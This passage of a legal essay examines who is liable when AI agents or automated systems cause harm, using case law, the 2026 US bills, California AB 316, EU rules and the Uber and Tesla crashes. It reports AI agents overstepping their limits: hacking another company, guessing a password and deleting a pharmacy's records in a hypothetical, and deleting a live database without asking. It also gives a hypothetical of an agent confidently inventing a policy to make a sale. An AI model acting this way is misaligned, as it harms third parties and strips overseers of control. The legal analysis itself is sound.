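The Munich ruling goes further than a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court treated Google's autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content, but held that Google generally had to act only once it knew a suggestion was unlawful. Like Rivers, the Munich judges attributed the words to the company without asking who had predicted them. They had less need to consider fault, because German law allows an injunction against a continuing wrong without proof of fault. A publisher seeking damages would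 normally have to prove it.

Security Management adds that the court denied the summaries free speech protection because an algorithm produced them. So Google must answer for the summaries as its own words but cannot defend them as an opinion. These two positions are compatible if an opinion is protected only when a person holds it, while responsibility for a publication depends only on who publishes it.

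### Whose knowledge counts

Gita's passenger can win without proving that anyone at the company knew the answer was false. Other claims depend on knowledge. Deceit, the civil wrong of lying, requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If an AI agent writes the statement and no employee sees it, a court has to decide whose state of mind to examine.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded by algorithm on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when there were too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its outside price data, and few orders remained. Quoine's software then made some customers buy B2C2's ether at about the fallback price, roughly 250 times the market rate.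 Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 had known it. Software had made the trades on both sides, so the majority held that what mattered was what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not realised that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, or meant to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

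That approach suits a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, so Boonen had in effect decided in advance what to charge. But nobody chooses beforehand what a language model will tell a ferry passenger. Its developer may never have heard of the ferry company, and Gita may have written only a page of instructions.

Lord Mance, dissenting, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have recognised an obvious mistake at once. This test works for an unpredictable agent because it does not depend on what anyone expected when the program was written. It is closer to foreseeability than to foresight, and it could count against a company even if all its staff were asleep at the time of the trades.

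Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose examining the AI system itself, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then place these findings in a diagram of causes and divide responsibility among the developers, deployers and users. The system would not become a legal person or a defendant.

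Mukherjee and Chang's main example is a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Because the request was lawful and the user knew nothing of the copying, it is hard to hold anyone liable under the usual rules. Mukherjee and Chang compare this with Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could do business with a fund their master had granted. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with it. A modern version might likewise distinguish between what an operator told an agent to do and what the agent did with the money or access it had received.

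An AI system's predictions are more useful for proving that a risk was foreseeable than for proving that anyone foresaw it. Suppose the log of Gita's agent contains the line "No rule on dogs found; a confident yes will probably sell the ticket." This is good evidence that the risk was detectable and that the company should have made the agent pass such questions to a person, but it is poor evidence of what Gita foresaw, because she never read it. Treating the prediction as hers could lead to her being held fraudulent when she was only careless. Such logs can also be unreliable, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

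### Ferguson and the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that an AI agent has a state of mind worth examining. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

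Ferguson also said that when companies claimed their agents had broken loose, audit trails often showed that people had told the agents to do what the companies were blaming them for. Where that is true, the hammer is a fair comparison, and the operator is in the same position as Ana. The comparison fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because a person who swings a hammer chooses what it hits, and on OpenAI's account nobody told its agents to break into another company.

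These were spoken remarks, and *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses that no rule, statute or court decision supports them. It also compares them with Ferguson's 2024 dissent from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued then that a provider should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The two positions are consistent, because Rytr supplied a tool to others, while a company that runs its own agent is using the tool itself. The FTC generally does not have to prove that a company intended to mislead in a deception case, so a company in Gita's position could be liable for false claims that none of its staff knew about.

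In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies towards keeping unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. A company without such logs would find it hard to show that its agent had done something nobody told it to do.

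## The 2026 bills: three ways to write foresight into law

Ferguson's comparison with a hammer doesn't settle who should pay when an agent picks the target itself. American legislators have given three answers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers liable for an agent's hacking, depending on what they knew or should have known. Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had been careful. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, keeps the usual rules of liability but stops defendants from blaming the agent.

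| Measure | Operator | Developer | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liable for knowingly or recklessly running an agent that causes hacking damage (accounts differ on which) | Liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and did not use reasonable safeguards | Knowledge or recklessness for operators, negligence for developers | Criminal punishment and damages |
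| Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Left to ordinary negligence law | Liable for harm even if it took reasonable care | Strict liability | Damages |
| California's AB 316 | May not plead that the AI acted autonomously | May not plead that the AI acted autonomously | Whatever the claim already requires, often negligence | Nothing new |

Suppose Ines runs a website in California that lists pharmacies' opening hours, and she tells an agent to update the list. One pharmacy's server limits how many pages a visitor can load. The agent guesses the administrator's password to remove the limit, then deletes the pharmacy's order records by mistake. Jonas, the pharmacy's owner, spends $30,000 restoring them. Ines did not expect this, and the agent had never done anything like it. The agent's developer knew from testing that it could break into poorly protected servers, and had given it the safeguards that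 a careful developer would use.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Ines has committed no offence under the main federal hacking statute, because she never intended to get into Jonas's server. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes that statute's mental elements as "calibrated to human actors". Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, a response to the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, would amend the statute to cover people whose agents do the hacking.

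Accounts differ on what an operator must have known to be liable. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026), published just before the senators announced the bill, describes a plan to make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design.

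If Ines had seen in last week's log that the agent guessed a password on someone else's site, she would suspect that it might do so again. Running it anyway could be reckless, as it was for Carla. But Ines would not *know* that it was going to break into anything, so a rule that requires knowledge would not cover her. The wording that 葉 reports is odd because it seems to make the agent the reckless one, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software.

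A more sensible rule would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent and is reckless about the damage it may do. The current statute is weakest against people who keep an agent running after warnings, as OpenAI did on 7 July. Few of them know that harm will follow, so requiring that knowledge would do little to fix that weakness.

Under the bill, a developer's liability depends partly on whether it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. Either foresight ("knew") or foreseeability ("should have known") is enough to meet this test. A developer would need much less specific information than Scherer's military commander, because the test is about what the agent can do rather than any particular attack. Any company that tests its models for hacking ability will have this knowledge, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Ines's developer had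 reasonable safeguards, so it would not be liable. Without them, it would be liable even though nobody there had thought about pharmacies.

This is close to an ordinary negligence rule, but the bill imposes criminal as well as civil liability. Murphy has said executives could face prison. An executive should not go to prison for the kind of lapse that would only cost Dan money. Requiring prosecutors to prove gross carelessness, as the *Model Penal Code* does, would mostly resolve this problem.

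The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. Those two offences normally require intent, so they would mainly affect people who deliberately direct an agent at a target.

Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. Neither house appears to have voted on it by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

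### The CLAIM Act draft

Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released her draft on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Jonas is a third party because he had no dealings with Ines or the company that built her agent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

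Jonas would therefore recover his $30,000 from the developer. He would still have to connect the damage to the developer's agent, but he would not need to show what anyone at the company expected or which safeguard was missing. His claim against Ines would fall under ordinary negligence law and would probably fail. If Ines had been careless, the developer might pay for her mistake and then try to recover the money from her, perhaps under its terms of service.

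Foreseeability can still matter under strict liability. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), the noise of a company's blasting for a logging road in Washington state frightened mother minks on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. American law imposes strict liability for blasting, but the state's Supreme Court refused to apply it because blasting is dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on animals.

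The House of Lords set a similar limit in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). Solvent spilled at a tannery had seeped through the ground into a borehole that supplied drinking water. The court held that the tannery did not have to pay, even under a rule that did not require carelessness, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened.

A court could limit the CLAIM Act in the same way unless the Act's final wording prevented it. Jonas would still win, because breaking into things is one of the main dangers of a capable agent. He might lose if the agent had only loaded his website at night and set off a traffic alert on his phone, and he had fallen downstairs on his way to check it.

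Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day. Trahan does not appear to have formally introduced her proposal by early December 2026.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) is the only one of the three that is law. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it added a section to the state's Civil Code that bars defendants from pleading that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

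The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records that TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the ban because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still answer it. The version that became law expressly protects evidence on all three subjects.

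Ines can therefore still argue that a reasonable operator would not have foreseen that a request to update some opening hours would lead to a break-in. She can dispute causation, for instance by showing that Jonas's disk had already failed. She can also argue that Jonas was partly at fault for choosing an easily guessed password, since California reduces a claimant's damages by their share of the fault. She can also raise ordinary defences, such as that he sued too late. But she could not ask a jury to assign 40 per cent of the fault to the agent, because the section allows evidence about the fault of a "person or entity" and an agent is legally neither.

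The statute thus bars Ines from arguing "the agent did this by itself, so I am not responsible" but lets her argue "nobody could have expected the agent to do this". Much of the same evidence supports both arguments. Judges will have to stop defendants from using the second to make the first in different words, and the statute's wording gives them little help. They could ask what the defendant should have expected of an agent with these abilities and this access, which would make the agent's independence a reason for care rather than an excuse.

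The practical effect is probably modest. The Senate committee knew of no case in which the banned defence had succeeded. A letter to the governor from supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) said the bill clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accepted that the bill would not make claimants' cases easier to prove. Jonas would probably lose against both Ines and the developer, because both took reasonable care.

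The answers change if someone was at fault. The next table shows who would probably have to compensate Jonas under each measure.

| Facts | Hawley–Murphy bill | CLAIM Act draft | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and the developer were both careful | Nobody | The developer | Nobody |
| The developer left out reasonable safeguards | The developer, which could also face prosecution | The developer | The developer |
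| Ines had seen the agent break into another site and ran it anyway | Ines, if recklessness is enough | The developer, and Ines in negligence | Ines |

Only the CLAIM Act draft compensates Jonas when everyone was careful. The other two leave him with the loss because nobody foresaw it and nobody should have done more to prevent it.

### Executive Order 14409

For now, federal prosecutors have to work with existing statutes. Section 4 of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It lists the identity fraud and wire fraud laws as well as the hacking statute, and expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for later use in a crime or for another unlawful purpose.

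According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, the order creates no new offences. A prosecutor who gives a case priority must still prove the same state of mind as before. The order also predates the attack on Hugging Face by more than a month. Its section on prosecutions is titled "Protection Against Criminal Actors" and describes people who use AI to break in, as Ana used her agent to lie. The order does little about an operator like Ines, whose agent broke in without her wanting it to.

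The order appears to remain in force in December 2026, although a president can revoke or rewrite an executive order at any time.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation.

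There is a good case for this. Legislators do not know which precautions will work on next year's agents, but a court can look at what a particular company did and could have done. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to find better precautions themselves. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's Senate hearing that judge-made law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He cited state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The law can also become stricter without a new statute. Independent Tribune notes that hacking by agents becomes easier to call foreseeable as it becomes more common.

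But negligence law makes creators liable only for what they build carelessly, so Jonas gets nothing from a careful developer. Taken literally, Bessent's remark describes Trahan's draft better than it describes the existing law he was defending.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is most plausible in criminal law, where Ines's lack of intention protects her and nobody can prosecute the agent. The problem is narrower in civil law, where it arises when everyone took reasonable care or when the victim cannot prove who was careless. Stanciuc adds that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be blamed.

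Weil's warning is a better argument for a duty to compensate than for creating new crimes. If nobody involved deserves punishment, there is nothing wrong with nobody going to prison for the harm. It is harder to justify making Jonas pay for a risk that other people created for their own profit.

The White House has also put pressure on AI companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Neither the commitment nor the instructions give Jonas grounds to sue.

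### Arguments over strict liability

Ohm himself urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. One reason to do so is that negligence law can discourage companies from testing their products. If a developer finds in testing that its model breaks into servers and releases the model anyway, the test results become evidence against the developer. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum essay, argues that no-fault liability removes this reason to avoid testing. The developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had tested, so it might as well test and prevent some of the harm. This argument is strong as long as nobody agrees on what careful testing involves. The Hawley–Murphy bill only partly solves the problem. A developer could not escape liability by staying ignorant of an ability it should have discovered, but its test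 results could still help show that its safeguards were inadequate.

The economist Steven Shavell identified another advantage of strict liability in 1980. A negligence court asks whether a company took enough care, but rarely whether it should have done less of the activity. A developer that must pay for every break-in, including those it could not have prevented at reasonable cost, has to consider them when it decides how many agents to release and for which tasks.

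Critics reply that the developer may then release too few agents. Most of the benefit of a useful agent goes to its users, but the developer would pay for all the harm to outsiders. Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing stressed competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said that "we must continue to innovate" and that she did not want the country to fall behind. How serious this objection is depends on how much harm agents do. A large developer can easily pay for damage like Jonas's if it is rare. Damage common enough to threaten the business is some evidence that the agent was not ready for release.

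A harder problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Commenters on the essay expect businesses to move risky models into subsidiaries with few assets, and private users to set up a company just to run an agent. One suggests requiring insurance, as most American states already do for drivers. Insurance would help with ordinary claims, though no policy is likely to cover a catastrophe in full.

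People who favour strict liability also disagree about who should bear it. Trahan chose developers, but the essay would make whoever *deploys* a model liable. If Google ran Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, Google would be liable for it. That seems fairer for downloadable models, because their developers cannot monitor how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. But it would make a private person who runs such a model at home pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented. Developers should be liable where they run the model themselves, as most do for their commercial agents, because they can then monitor and change it.

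The essay goes much further than Trahan by extending its rule to crimes. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it and then treat the company as having acted with that intent. Under this approach, OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face. One commenter objected that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. The objection is surely right, because convicting someone of a crime blames them for a choice, and the owner did not make that choice. Other commenters repeatedly asked for a case in which criminal liability without fault would achieve something that existing remedies could not, and the replies were not very convincing. These objections don't apply to a rule that only makes developers pay compensation.

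### The European Union's rules

The European Union already imposes strict liability for defective products, and its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly extends this to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but does not have to prove fault. A court will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to learn after sale affects it. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu similarly argues that developers should not escape liability because of unpredictability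 they chose.

Foreseeability still matters to some extent. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It resembles the defence that succeeded in the case of the cracked ampoules, except that the burden of proof is on the manufacturer.

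Even so, if Jonas's pharmacy were in Lyon, the directive would not compensate him for its lost order records. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury and damage to certain property and data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Jonas could claim for lost family photographs if the agent was defective. The directive also does not cover Ines, who used the agent but did not make it.

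In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered operators such as Ines. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's proven carelessness caused what the AI did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against Ines in Europe would therefore depend on the negligence law of the country concerned, and Jonas would usually have to prove that she was careless and that her carelessness caused the agent to enter his server.

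## The Uber test car: blaming the person who was meant to watch

Nobody was watching Ines's agent when it broke into Jonas's server. Some companies pay a person to watch an automated system and step in if it goes wrong, and that person is the easiest one to blame when it does. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system and was testing it on public roads, so it was both developer and operator. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee who sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, but did not charge the company.

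### What the car and the driver did

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
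| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle in its path and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
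| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, and by then hard braking could no longer do so.

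Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent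 the crash.

### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" and returned the case to the first office.

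Arizona's law on corporate crime may explain the decision. A company there is generally guilty of a felony only if it breaches a specific legal duty, or if a director or senior manager takes part in the crime, authorises it or recklessly tolerates it. No rule required the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, and Arizona had no safety review for companies that wanted to test such cars. A prosecutor would probably have had to prove that a senior manager realised safety drivers were looking away and let the tests continue.

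The NTSB's findings, published eight months after Polk's letter, make that idea less far-fetched. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had installed cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Someone at Uber therefore knew that safety drivers used their phones, but the findings don't show what any senior manager concluded from this. A prosecutor of OpenAI would face the same gap in the evidence.

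The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and the state's weak supervision of testing. These are not findings of legal fault, and federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil trials for damages. No such trial took place because Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

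Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reports. Under the agreement described by ABC15, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a less serious crime than negligent homicide but one that requires a more culpable state of mind. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death by grossly failing to notice a serious risk. Endangerment requires recklessness, so Vasquez admitted that she had known of a risk and disregarded it, though not that she had caused a death. Because plea agreements are bargains, hers is weak evidence of what she was thinking. But recklessness seems the more accurate description if she was watching a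 show, because anyone doing that at the wheel would realise they might miss something.

### The duty to watch

The criminal law does not usually punish people for failing to prevent harm unless they had a duty to prevent it, and a job can create that duty. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English railway company paid a gatekeeper to keep the gate shut at a level crossing whenever a train was due. He left it open and went to lunch, and a train hit a hay cart and killed a man. The court convicted the gatekeeper of manslaughter, although his contract was with the railway, not with the people using the road.

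Vasquez's job gave her a similar duty, and so did Arizona's traffic law, which requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch videos at the wheel. She might have argued that the computer was the driver. An American court had rejected a simpler version of that argument in *State v Packin* (1969), where a man accused of speeding in New Jersey blamed his cruise control. The court held that someone who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it.

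A supervisor must also have reason to expect that the system may fail. Uber's training included motorised dummies that stepped out in front of the car, and its safety drivers said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned Vasquez that it was handing back control, and she had taken over within three seconds. She only had to foresee that someone might be in the road while she was looking elsewhere, not that Herzberg in particular would be, much as the workmen in *Hughes* only had to foresee that a child might get burned.

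### How well people watch reliable machines

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at this kind of work. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported an experiment prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

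Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant, an effect the researchers called complacency.

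The same researchers found that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. This counts somewhat against Vasquez, who had little to do except watch and gave herself a second task by starting the show. But their sessions were short, and Mackworth's results suggest that even people with nothing else to do get worse at watching over time. Boredom is also one reason people pick up their phones, and Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

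Uber could have expected some of its safety drivers to stop paying attention, since it had already dismissed nine people for using their phones. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that Google had changed the direction of its self-driving project after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in difficult situations. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the agency's findings.

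Uber also had precautions available. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also worked with Volvo to keep the factory-fitted emergency braking on. Some of these measures took engineering work, but Uber had only recently removed the second person, and it already had recordings it could have checked. These facts would have given a negligence claim substantial support.

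### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main examples are older than self-driving cars. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve jammed open. Operators made things worse by shutting off pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured a water level the operators needed to know, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot had handed control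 to the pilots, who pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. The press focused on the pilots, though the manufacturer had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and was concerned more with public blame than with legal liability. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might be charged.

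The obvious reply is that Vasquez accepted the duty when she took the role. Uber gave her three weeks of training, told her not to use a phone and paid her to watch the road. She had far more control than the reactor's operators, because she could see where the car was going and had a brake pedal. It is hard to see why she was not responsible for the car if Pittwood was responsible for the gate.

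That reply defeats the claim that she was blameless, but accepting a job does not lengthen a person's attention span. If she had watched the road for an hour and then briefly lost focus, her promise to stay alert would have been a poor reason to punish her, especially since Uber was better placed than she was to know that people cannot keep such promises. Choosing to watch a show is different. Charging Vasquez was less of a problem than the way her guilt made Uber's part easier to overlook. Her lapse and Uber's failure to guard against it were separate faults, and prosecutors can charge more than one defendant.

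### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can also assign each party a percentage of the fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

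Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

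McGee was a customer, so Tesla was not vicariously liable for his driving as an employer would have been. To hold Tesla liable, the jury had to find the company itself at fault. It could do so without excusing McGee, because a driver's inattention can be both his own fault and a danger that the manufacturer should have designed for.

The verdict may not last. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla appealed and still argues that the driver's negligence caused the crash. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, objecting that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot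 crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal appears to be pending as of December 2026.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle in advance when the person in the driving seat is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to step in at once. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", does not commit an offence, such as speeding or dangerous driving, because of how the car drives. That person is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

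The protection can end if the car signals the person to take over. The signal must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, so an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would not qualify. A person who ignores a valid signal becomes responsible for the driving once the time to respond has run out.

A company must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. A regulator can fine that company, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

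The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both cars needed a person to watch them. It prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the owner for not watching the road, which is one way to create a moral crumple zone. It gives much less protection to people whose job is to watch a system that still needs supervision.

### Information, time and the power to stop

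Elish compares accidents partly by what the people in charge could know and do. Another example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. A software error made its display show that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment and gave patients massive overdoses. The comparison suggests that a supervisor needs three things before it is fair to blame them for a system's failure.

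| Supervisor | Information | Time | Power to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 technicians | None, because the display was wrong | No warning to react to | Yes, but no reason to use it |
| Three Mile Island operators | Misleading | Hours | Controls, but limited authority |
| Air France pilots | Available but confusing | About four minutes | Yes, though neither could feel what the other was doing |
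| Vasquez | A clear view, had she looked | Two to four seconds | A brake and a steering wheel |

The information a supervisor needs includes how the system is likely to fail. A safety driver who doesn't know that the car may delay braking could reasonably wait for it to brake. A supervisor without this information may foresee that something could go wrong but not know what to look for.

Time is the hardest condition to judge because it depends on when one starts counting. Vasquez had about a second left when she looked up, which was too little, so the blame has to rest on her earlier decision to look down, when she still had time and knew the risk. If even an attentive driver would have had only half a second, looking down would have made no difference, and the fault would have been Uber's for relying on a human at all.

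The power to stop a system has to be usable in practice. An employee who expects to be fired for halting a test has less of that power, even with a stop button in front of them. The company usually decides how much of all three its supervisors have. If it knows they lack one of the three, it can foresee the failure better than they can and should take more of the blame. This applies, for example, when a company asks a worker to approve a software agent's actions faster than anyone could read them.

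## The deleted PocketOS database: when an agent should stop and ask

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds without asking him first, so he had no chance to stop it, whereas Rafaela Vasquez had a few seconds in which she could have braked.

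### The deletion

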